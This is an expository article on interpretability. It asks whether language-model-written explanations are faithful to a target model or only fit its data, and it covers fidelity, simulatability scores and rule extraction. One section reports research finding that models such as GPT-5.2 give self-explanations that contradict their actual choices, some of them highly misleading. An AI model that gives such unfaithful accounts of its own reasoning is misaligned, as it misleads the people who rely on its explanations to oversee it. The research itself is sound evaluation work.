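# Whether explanations written by language models describe the model or only its data

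## What it means to explain a model and not its data

Machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs by arithmetic that no person wrote down, and interpretability research tries to describe that arithmetic in terms people can follow. In recent years, researchers have used language models for much of this work. A language model can state the rule behind a classifier's outputs, name one unit inside a network, or work out what a network computes from a file of numbers. Its explanation is a sentence or a short program that anyone can read, but it may be true only of the data the network was trained on and not of the network itself.

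Suppose a hospital runs a network that flags chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, a condition in which air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a plastic tube that shows on the X-ray as a thin line. Most of the positive images in the training data were taken after that treatment, and the network has learned a shortcut. It flags every image that shows a drain and no others. An auditor who does not know this shows a language model twenty X-rays, with the network's verdict on each, and asks for the rule. The reply is that the network flags images with visible air between the lung and the chest wall. That is the textbook sign of the condition, and the rule matches the network's verdicts on all twenty images.

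The network is the *target model*, which the auditor wants to explain, and the language model is the *explainer*. A *label* is the correct answer recorded in the data, here the doctors' diagnosis. *Accuracy* is how often a rule or a model matches the label. *Fidelity* is how often a rule gives the same output as the target model, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose there are 1,000 new X-rays, and air is visible in every patient with the diagnosis and in nobody else.

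| X-rays | Label | Target model | Textbook rule (visible air) | Drain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 with collapsed lung and drain | yes | flag | flag | flag |
| 20 with collapsed lung, no drain | yes | no flag | flag | no flag |
| 10 with drain for another reason | no | flag | no flag | flag |
| 790 with neither | no | no flag | no flag | no flag |

The network's accuracy is 97%. The textbook rule has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 97%, while the drain rule has an accuracy of 97% and a fidelity of 100%. An auditor who ranks the rules by how well they match the diagnoses will keep the textbook rule, which doesn't describe the network correctly. Ranking by fidelity gives the right order, but the rules differ on only thirty images, and a random sample of twenty images will more likely than not include none of them. The hospital bought the network to find collapsed lungs that nobody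 has treated yet, and twenty of those thirty images show one.

Real networks rely on such shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, lists chest drains that served as a proxy for collapsed lungs and a case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blanked out parts of 93,203 chest X-rays covering five diagnoses. For all five, networks trained on whole images did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. Some of the useful signal may lie in tissue just beside the lungs, since scores rose considerably when the visible area included a box around them. On photographs of the retina, by contrast, networks performed near chance if they were never shown the optic disc, where doctors look for signs of glaucoma.

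### Three claims, each stronger than the last

The modest claim is that the textbook rule matches the network's outputs on the X-rays the hospital ordinarily takes. This is nearly true, since they match on 97% of them. It would be exactly true in a hospital that took X-rays only after treatment and fitted drains to nobody else, and no further X-rays from that hospital would be evidence against it.

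A stronger claim is that the rule matches the network's outputs on any input, including images no hospital would produce. If someone paints the drain out of an X-ray but leaves the air, the rule still flags the image and the network does not. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) documents the same gap in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The experimenters trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then built simplified versions by compressing or clustering the networks' internal values. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on systematically new ones. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the reverse happened. In both cases the simplified version was an inaccurate description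 of the original on those inputs, even when it performed better.

Almost no explanation short enough to be useful is strictly true of the model on every input, because it leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue this from the pigeonhole principle, and Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, makes much the same point. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating the truth of an explanation as a matter of degree and vouching for it only on a particular task or a particular set of similar inputs. The auditor would then specify which inputs the explanation covers, such as frontal X-rays of adults, including edited ones.

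Suppose the auditor has found the drain rule and it holds for every possible image. The auditor still doesn't know how the network computes its outputs. One network might contain a single detector that responds to a drain anywhere in the picture. Another might contain two, one for the left side of the chest and one for the right, and flag the image when either responds. The two networks would always give the same outputs, but the explanation "a single drain detector controls the output" would be true only of the first. An engineer who believed it of the second would switch off one detector and leave half the shortcut in place. The strongest claim about an explanation is that it names the internal steps that produce the outputs. This is a claim about *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation is true of how the target model reaches its outputs. Fidelity is evidence for faithfulness but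 does not establish it.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Networks that do arithmetic are a counterexample. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small networks trained on addition that wraps around, as hours do, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The task has a finite number of possible inputs, so two networks that answer all of them correctly always make the same predictions. Yet some networks place the numbers on a circle and add their angles (the clock), while others with similar architectures average two points on the circle and get the answer from the position of the midpoint (the pizza). Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could change which method it learned.

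According to a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), clock and pizza networks nevertheless both carry out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which rebuilds a number from its remainders. So whether two networks take the same steps depends on the level of detail at which the steps are described, and an explanation of a network's internals is hard to check until its author specifies that level.

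The ordering of the claims also assumes that the explanation is complete. "This unit responds to drains" can be true and still predict the outputs badly, because other routes through the network lead to the same flag. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count such incompleteness among the field's main limitations.

### The parts inside a network

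A few terms cover most of the parts named in explanations of internal steps. *Weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. A network's file consists mostly of weights. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes for each input, layer by layer. A *neuron* is one position in a layer. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, then applies a simple function to that sum to produce its activation. The hospital's network might have a neuron whose activation is high whenever the image contains a thin bright tube.

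A single weight seldom means anything by itself. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) reordered the neurons in the middle layer of two small networks and flipped the signs of half of them. This changed every weight without changing the function that either network computes. Neurons are easier to label, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns across many neurons that each correspond to one recognisable concept. A common tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the target model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set. For large language models, the set contains millions. Barez and colleagues caution that many of these patterns may play no causal part in what the target model does.

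*Attention heads* are parts of transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, a head computes how much weight to give each token it can access, then carries over information from the tokens with the most weight. A typical explanation of a head is "it fetches the name that appeared earlier in the sentence". A *circuit* is a group of heads, neurons or features that together produce one behaviour.

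### How language models come to write explanations

The auditor used the method that takes the least compute, putting examples and outputs into one prompt and taking the first answer. *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer* (2025) does this for a classifier that judges whether two pieces of code are copies of each other. The prompt contains similar pairs of code, the classifier's verdicts and confidence scores on them, and an instruction to explain. The same method works for neurons and features, with activations in place of verdicts. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) attached a reliability score to each explanation, which at least helps readers spot a bad one. In a single pass, the explainer can still base its answer on what it learned about collapsed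 lungs in training instead of on the examples.

Other systems search for an explanation by having a language model propose many candidates, scoring each with a program, and returning the best to the language model for revision. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* to explain how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They collected 90,000 moves from each language model and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write and revise short programs to predict them. They scored each program on how well it predicted moves outside the fitting data and how easy its code was to understand. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks the opponent in a more elaborate way than the best program for humans. Wang and colleagues warn that because the programs were selected for prediction, they may not correspond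 to the mechanisms that cause the behaviour. The study therefore provides evidence for the claim about ordinary data, but none yet for the claim about internal steps.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for a description of what an image classifier responds to. An image generator turns a short text into a picture, the classifier rates the picture, one language model criticises the text using that rating, and a second rewrites it. The classifier's output is the only number that guides the loop.

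In any search for an explanation, what the score measures determines whether the result describes a model or the data, though the two kinds of explanation could look alike. The system in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) has a language model write classification rules directly from labelled data. There is no target model, and the rules are a model of the data, as intended. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers rules from an existing text classifier and reports that they agree with that classifier 93.3% of the time on average over six yes-or-no tasks.

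The most expensive explainers are agents, which choose their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one to explain attention heads and other circuit components. Claude Opus 4.1 reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and requests the next tests, which may include interventions (deliberate changes to the network's internal values). The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per component but did no better overall than the same model interpreting a fixed set of results in a single pass. *AnyBottle* (2026) judges MAIA, an earlier agent for vision models, too expensive to use on thousands of features but affordable for a handful. An agent in the hospital case could paint out the drain and check whether the model's output changes, but only if drains were among its hypotheses.

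### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reasons. An explanation can be one without being the other. They give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations. Its output will sound right, but nothing ties it to the model it is supposed to explain. They also imagine a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. The textbook rule for collapsed lungs is also plausible but unfaithful, and a doctor on the review panel would readily approve it.

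Two of their guidelines apply directly to explanations by language models. The first is that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and need no explanation. The second is that the test should not use labels, because labels reflect views of what the model ought to do, and a wrong output needs explaining as much as a right one. The second guideline is easy to break. Carnemolla and colleagues measured their descriptions partly by how close they were to the true names of the classes. "A plastic tube" would score badly on that test, even though it is the faithful answer for the hospital's network. They also checked whether the descriptions reveal shortcuts, which comes closer to testing faithfulness.

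An explanation can also be useful without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, but none of the highlights would accurately explain the model's decisions.

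The word "faithful" has changed meaning. Li cites Jacovi and Goldberg but defines faithfulness differently, as truth to the relationships between features and outcomes in the data. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, trained several accurate models on them, and computed how much each input mattered to each model. The importance of length of credit history was 27.7 in one model and 35.4 in another, compared with 31.25 in the formula. Li concludes from this spread that we cannot determine from the data alone which explanation reflects the truth. But 27.7 may be the right answer for someone explaining the first model, and an explainer that changed it to 31.25 would be describing the formula.

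*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can differ across tasks and models. One such test, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing and explained its choice by the principle of not taking active measures. That principle implies the same answer with the men and women swapped, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve when the researchers swapped them.

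## Turning a written explanation into predictions

The rule "the network flags images that show a drain" has no fidelity score until someone uses it to predict the network's verdicts. It scored 100% in the hospital example only because its reader could tell, for every image, whether a drain was visible. So the score depends partly on the errors and knowledge of the person or model making the predictions.

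A program or formula makes predictions by itself. So does a *surrogate*, a simpler model or rule that stands in for the target model. Any other text needs a *simulator*, which is a person, program or language model that uses the explanation to predict what the target model will do. A simulator can work from almost any sentence, but it also has *prior knowledge*, meaning beliefs about the task, the dataset or published findings from before it saw the target model. A simulator with medical training could predict most of the hospital network's flags without an explanation.

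### Programs and formulas

Code is the easiest kind of explanation to score. Two people who run the same rock-paper-scissors program from Wang and colleagues get the same predictions. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of seminar notes, reports a proposal to explain neurons in a programming language, because many of the best-scoring English explanations are extremely vague. But a program for the drain rule would need another trained model to find drains in pixels, and that model would make errors of its own.

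A written description of a formula can be checked by having a second reader try to reconstruct the formula from it. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) applies this round-trip check to formulas from symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of measurements. One language model, the explainer, describes the formula in words, and a second writes a formula from the description. A program then evaluates both formulas on 200 inputs and accepts the description if they never differ by more than 2% of the outcome's standard deviation. Otherwise the explainer moves to the next of five levels of detail, which range from one sentence on the overall trend to a term-by-term account.

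Suppose the formula is 3a − 2ab. The explanation "The output grows with a, but less so when b is high" is true, but a reader might turn it into 3a − ab. When a and b are both 1, the original formula gives 1 and the reader's version gives 2, so the explanation fails to predict the output.

Across 250 runs on five datasets, 84% ended with an accepted text. On one dataset, the formulas explained only 12–30% of the variance in the data, yet 90% of the runs passed. Comparing those texts with the data would have penalised them for the formulas' poor fit. On another dataset, the search produced a simple product of two variables, although a longer formula with a square root had generated the data. The second model recovered the product in all fifty runs, which it could hardly have done by recalling the benchmark's published formula.

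The check has weak points. Llama 3 8B played both roles, and two copies of one model may interpret a sentence in the same way when a person would not. After a failed first attempt, the second model also saw its wrong formula and the size of the error, which gave it information about the target model beyond the text. A failure may also come from the second model rather than the explanation, since in four of the five datasets the level of detail required varied more between repeated runs on one formula than between formulas. Finally, the explainer was given the formula, which nobody has for an X-ray network, so the check tests whether the wording is accurate, not whether an explainer can discover what a network does.

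### Surrogates assembled from an explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose judging an explanation by how well one can rebuild the target model's outputs from it. They tried this on four common methods that produce numbers instead of text. One example is the partial dependence plot, a curve that shows, for each value of one input variable, what the target model's average output would be if every case had that value. To predict the output for a new case, they read each curve at the case's value and add the readings to a constant. If the average predicted risk is 30%, and the curves give +10 points for a patient's age and −5 for blood pressure, the rebuilt prediction is 35%. The score is R² on cases that weren't used to produce the explanation. It is 1 if the rebuilt predictions match the target model's outputs and 0 if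 they do no better than predicting the average every time.

This procedure fits only the constant. In an earlier approach, researchers trained a student model with the help of explanations and attributed the student's improvement to them. Selbæk and Hammer object that a strong student can find structure in the data that isn't in the explanation, and that changing the student can reverse the ranking of two explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one simulator with explanations and another without, then subtracts the second simulator's accuracy from the first's. This removes what a simulator learns from the examples alone, but the result still depends on how well the simulator can use an explanation.

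On 13 real datasets, SHAP, a method that divides each output among the input variables, scored 0.80. Partial dependence scored 0.70, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, scored 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every method's score fell below zero, so the score depends on the explanation's content. In a less reassuring control, they made curves directly from the target model's predictions, without an explanation method, and fitted weights for every set of curves. These curves scored 0.78, compared with 0.82 for SHAP.

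They also warn that a prediction can appear to use an explanation without depending on it. The SHAP values for a case always add up to the target model's output minus its average output, so someone who predicts a new case by averaging the totals of its neighbours is only averaging the neighbours' outputs. Invented SHAP values with the same totals would earn the same score.

Adding curves together cannot express a rule such as "flag a drain only if the patient is over sixty", in which one variable changes the effect of another. The method also requires an effect for every value of every variable, which few written explanations supply.

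### Simulators and the scoring of neuron labels

For most sentences, then, the only option is a simulator. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the version that researchers still use for neurons. The target model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure, which runs as follows for each neuron:

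1. Run the target model on 50,000 pieces of text, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the 20 pieces on which it is highest.
2. Show the explainer text from this set with the activations marked, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the simulator the explanation and some text without activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
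4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation's score.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. The scale doesn't matter, so a simulator that predicts half of every activation still scores 1.

The choice of text in step 3 matters because most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain no activation to predict. Researchers therefore often mix text that activates the neuron strongly with random text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used five fragments of each kind, 640 tokens in all, to score features, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which includes this score as one of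 four, reports that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in scores.

In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as target models got larger.

An explanation can score highly and still be wrong. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "activates on the word *stop*" is too broad, but this barely lowers its score. If the 640 tokens contain five cases of "don't stop" and no other "stop", the broad explanation gets a perfect 1. If they also contain five cases such as "bus stop", on which the feature does not activate, half of the predicted activations are wrong. The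 correlation is still about 0.70, because the simulator is right about the hundreds of other tokens, on which the feature is inactive. Checking labels by eye has a similar problem. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, criticises crowdsourced evaluations for typically using only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes the results unreliable.

OpenAI acknowledged that a high-scoring explanation might describe only a correlation and so fail on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations by intervention, and they did poorly. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), even a randomly initialised sparse autoencoder had a mean score clearly above zero.

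### When the simulator already knows the task

A competent classifier's outputs are easier to guess in advance than a neuron's activations. Suppose a radiologist who is given the textbook rule for collapsed lungs predicts 97% of the hospital network's classifications correctly. Without the rule, the radiologist would still look for air around the lung and still score 97%. The high score comes from the radiologist's training, and it would be the same with almost any explanation that the radiologist ignored.

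Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, measured how far language models do the same. Their simulators predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that assigns biographies to occupations. The researchers chose test items so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them, which means a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Simulators given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without any classifier outputs or explanation, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

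A score of 0.7 on such a set requires a simulator to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably the same ambiguous texts mislead both models. The simulator made these shared mistakes without being given any explanation, so they are weaker evidence that an explanation describes the target model than an auditor might assume.

Adding explanations had little effect on simulators' scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the class "dentist" with "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Simulators averaged 0.712 with either explanation. Telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on a task with classes that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could not solve the problem itself. Poché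 and colleagues caution that these results do not prove that simulators ignored the explanations. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

One fix is to hide the class names. If the simulator has to answer "Class 0" or "Class 1", it can't predict the answer only from knowing what a surgeon does. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing which name each class stands for. Poché and colleagues wrote explanations that did only this, and these beat every genuine method. The researchers recommend including such a baseline whenever the classes are anonymous.

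Explanations of single outputs can leak the answer more directly. For example, "The network saw a drain, so it flagged the image" states the output the simulator is supposed to predict. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) handles this by checking whether the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. It then computes the average improvement separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, and takes the plain average of the two, so both groups count equally regardless of their size. Suppose 900 explanations out of 1,000 leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 100 raise it by 2. The ordinary average is 27.2 points and the adjusted figure is 16.

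*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that the data used to evaluate neuron labels also contains structural shortcuts. One of its controls trains the same simulator with the explanation left blank, which shows how well the simulator predicts activations from the text and its training alone.

### Measuring the gain

The general remedy is to run the simulator with and without the explanation, and to credit the explanation only with the difference. *Simulatability* in this sense is how much an explanation improves a simulator's predictions of the target model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design for questions about a passage of text, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it with both people and language models as simulators.

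A gain of three points means little if the simulator started at 60% and a great deal if it started at 97%. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide by the largest gain that was possible. They call the result *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Accuracy here is measured against the target model's outputs, not the labels. An NSG of 1 means that the explanation removed every error, 0 means that it made no difference, and a negative value means that it misled the simulator. In the hospital example, a simulator with medical knowledge would produce figures like these:

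| What the simulator reads | Correct predictions of 1,000 | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 970 | – | – |
| Textbook rule | 970 | 0 points | 0 |
| Drain rule, but it overlooks 15 faint drains | 985 | 1.5 points | 0.5 |
| Drain rule, and it sees every drain | 1,000 | 3 points | 1 |

The textbook rule now gets no credit for its 97%. The third row also shows that a true explanation can score well below 1 because the simulator misperceives images. With so few errors to remove, three images more or fewer change the measure by 0.1. Mayne and colleagues warn about this instability, and Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the target model gets wrong, which lowers the starting accuracy.

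### Self-explanations from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to language models' explanations of their own answers, so each model was both target model and explainer. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon resign. They paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset, which gave 7,000 pairs. In the medical and business datasets, the two cases differed in at most two attributes, such as age and cholesterol. A simulator received the first question, the target model's answer to it and the second question, and predicted the target model's answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The results are averages over five simulators, all of them language models.

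Explanations from all 18 models made the simulators more accurate. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, or an NSG of 36%. Across all models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. NSG falls short of 100% partly because some target models answer inconsistently. For Qwen 3 32B, even a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of only 78%.

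Failures are hard to see in the averages. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading it. Among the ten models for which they list figures, the rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. On the moral dilemmas, where GPT-5.2 changed its choice when the sexes were swapped, the average NSG was only 6%, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset. One Gemma model scored −30% on the dilemmas, so the simulators would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

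A positive gain could still come from the explainer's knowledge of heart disease rather than from information about the target model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Target model's family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
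| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. In a post about the paper, they say this knowledge might come from introspection or from what a model learned about itself in training.

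In the last column, explanations from a model describing its own answer, rather than the target model's, produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Models with similar training may decide by similar criteria, so an account of one may also be true of another. But an explanation could also help just by stating medical common sense. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and only the extra two to four points are clearly specific to the target model.

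Explanations also made simulators less likely to predict a change when the target model gave the same answer to both questions. Simulators made this error in 17–39% of such cases without an explanation and 12–20% with one. Stronger simulators made it less often and gained less from explanations. Accuracy rose by about 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 11 or 12 for the three weaker simulators. The measured gain therefore depends on the simulator, and a weak simulator can make an explanation look more informative than it would be to an expert.

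A stronger baseline can remove the gain altogether. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected surprising behaviour from ordinary use of language models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The simulator, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. The edits that made no difference were hard to rule out, because the investigating agent had selected each one as worth testing.

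Karvonen and colleagues then let the simulator consult one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as labelled features. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro did any better with them. The tools' descriptions sometimes corrected the simulator's answer and sometimes misled it, and the two effects offset each other. The descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but they rarely connected the two. When Karvonen and colleagues searched one tool's output for the edits that did change the behaviour, they found an explicit statement of the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

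## Scoring a rule against the labels or against the model

Once an explanation yields predictions, an auditor can score them for accuracy or for fidelity. In the hospital example, the textbook rule scored higher on accuracy, but the drain rule scored higher on fidelity. The same conflict can arise for any target model that makes errors, and researchers encountered it long before language models wrote explanations.

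### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

In the late 1980s, researchers began trying to turn trained neural networks into lists of if-then rules, a task they called rule extraction. Most judged their rules by four criteria that Andrews and colleagues proposed in 1995: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether rules from different training runs classify the same way) and comprehensibility (how few and how short the rules are). Zhou argued in *Rule Extraction* (2004) that rules often cannot have both high fidelity and high accuracy. An algorithm that Zhou and colleagues published the year before gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and the reverse in another. The four criteria did not determine which configuration was better.

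On any input the network gets wrong, extracted rules lose accuracy if they copy the network's answer and lose fidelity if they give the correct one. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, so rules that are more accurate than the network must disagree with it on some inputs. Several groups had reported extracted rules that generalised better than the original networks. Zhou pointed out that raising the fidelity of such rules would probably make them less accurate.

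Zhou answered that the field had confused two projects. Rule extraction *using* a neural network aims to produce an accurate model that people can read. The network is only a tool for building that model, so the rules don't have to be faithful to it. Rule extraction *for* a neural network aims to understand the network, so the rules' accuracy doesn't matter. Rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable here, because they don't show how it works. Zhou considered the first project the field's main goal, but an auditor who has to explain the hospital's network needs the second.

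Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) reports that many researchers continued to mix the two ways of scoring a rule. Bewley calls it "an actively bad result" when a rule meant to explain a model generalises better than the model, since the rule may hide the model's limitations. Even a paper on "rule extraction" may contain no evidence about fidelity. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) places earlier work on tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, among the work judged mainly by accuracy on new data.

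Bewley studies agents, programs that act repeatedly in an environment, such as a controller that drives a simulated car. An agent's actions have no correct labels, only a reward that accumulates over time, and two agents can earn the same reward by acting quite differently. Fidelity is also ambiguous, because an auditor could measure it in the situations the agent encounters, in those the readable copy encounters when it drives, or in a few situations of special interest. The first two sets differ because one different turn of the wheel can take the copy to places the agent never reaches.

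In one experiment that Bewley cites, researchers trained decision trees to copy driving agents. The largest trees matched the agents on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Researchers would therefore choose a different tree depending on whether they scored its driving or its step-by-step fidelity to the agents. Bewley agrees with Zhou that there is no sensible compromise between the two goals, and advises researchers to commit to one before they start.

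### Why the model's errors matter most

A short formula shows where the conflict comes from when there are only two possible answers, such as "flag" and "no flag". Let e_f be the target model's error rate, e_g the rule's error rate, and b the share of all cases on which both are wrong. If both are wrong they must agree, because there is only one wrong answer to give. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The model alone is wrong on e_f − b of the cases, and the rule alone on e_g − b. Subtracting both from 1 gives

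fidelity = 1 − e_f − e_g + 2b

Suppose the target model is 90% accurate and a search has produced two candidate rules. Rule A is 97% accurate. It is wrong on 3% of cases, so b is somewhere between 0 and 3%, and its fidelity is between 87% and 93%. It reproduces at most 30% of the model's errors. Rule B is only 89% accurate but has a fidelity of 98%. Solving the formula for b gives 9.5%, so rule B reproduces 95% of the model's errors. In 1,000 cases, the counts are as follows:

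| | Both right | Only the rule wrong | Only the model wrong | Both wrong | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A, lowest fidelity | 870 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 97% | 87% |
| Rule A, highest fidelity | 900 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 97% | 93% |
| Rule B | 885 | 15 | 5 | 95 | 89% | 98% |

A search that selects rules by accuracy returns rule A, even though rule B describes this model much better. Selecting by the average of accuracy and fidelity may also return rule A, since rule B averages 93.5% and rule A could average as much as 95%.

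Most of the agreement in the table comes from cases that the model gets right. Any accurate rule will agree with the model there, whatever method the model uses, so the telling figure is how often the rule agrees with the model's errors. An auditor who has only the usual summary figures can still work it out, because the formula rearranges to

share of the model's errors reproduced = ½ + (fidelity − rule's accuracy) ÷ 2e_f

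Rule B reproduces 0.5 + 0.09 ÷ 0.2, or 95%, of the model's errors. In the hospital example, the textbook rule reproduces 0% of them and the drain rule 100%. A rule reproduces more than half of the model's errors exactly when its fidelity is higher than its accuracy, so comparing the two is a quick check on any published rule.

The auditor also needs to know how often the rule matches the model's correct answers, because a useless rule that always gave the wrong label would reproduce all of the model's errors. Rule B matches 885 of the model's 900 correct answers, so it passes this check too.

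Rare classes can inflate fidelity in a similar way. In the hospital example, the rule "never flag anything" agrees with the network on 810 of 1,000 images but on none of the 190 that the network flags. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, describes computing fidelity separately for each class as a remedy for unbalanced data.

With more than two classes, the model and the rule can both be wrong and still disagree. The last term of the formula then becomes b + s, where s is the share of cases on which they give the same wrong answer, and the auditor should divide s, not b, by the model's error rate.

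The conflict arises only in cases that the model gets wrong, so it is easy to overlook. Correcting a rule on any other case raises both scores. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports both situations in distillation, which trains a student network to copy a teacher network. When the two had the same architecture, giving the student more images to copy from raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its test accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher only because it had failed to copy it. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together.

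A rule's accuracy can therefore be a rough guide to its fidelity while the rule is far less accurate than the model, but it becomes misleading as the rule's accuracy approaches the model's. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student language model's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

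### Errors that any competent rule would share

A rule can reproduce some of the model's errors without describing the model. Poché and colleagues' simulators reproduced some of them without seeing any explanation. Mistakes in the labels can also produce shared errors. If a doctor recorded the wrong diagnosis, the network and the textbook rule may both be right about the patient, but the auditor will count a shared error.

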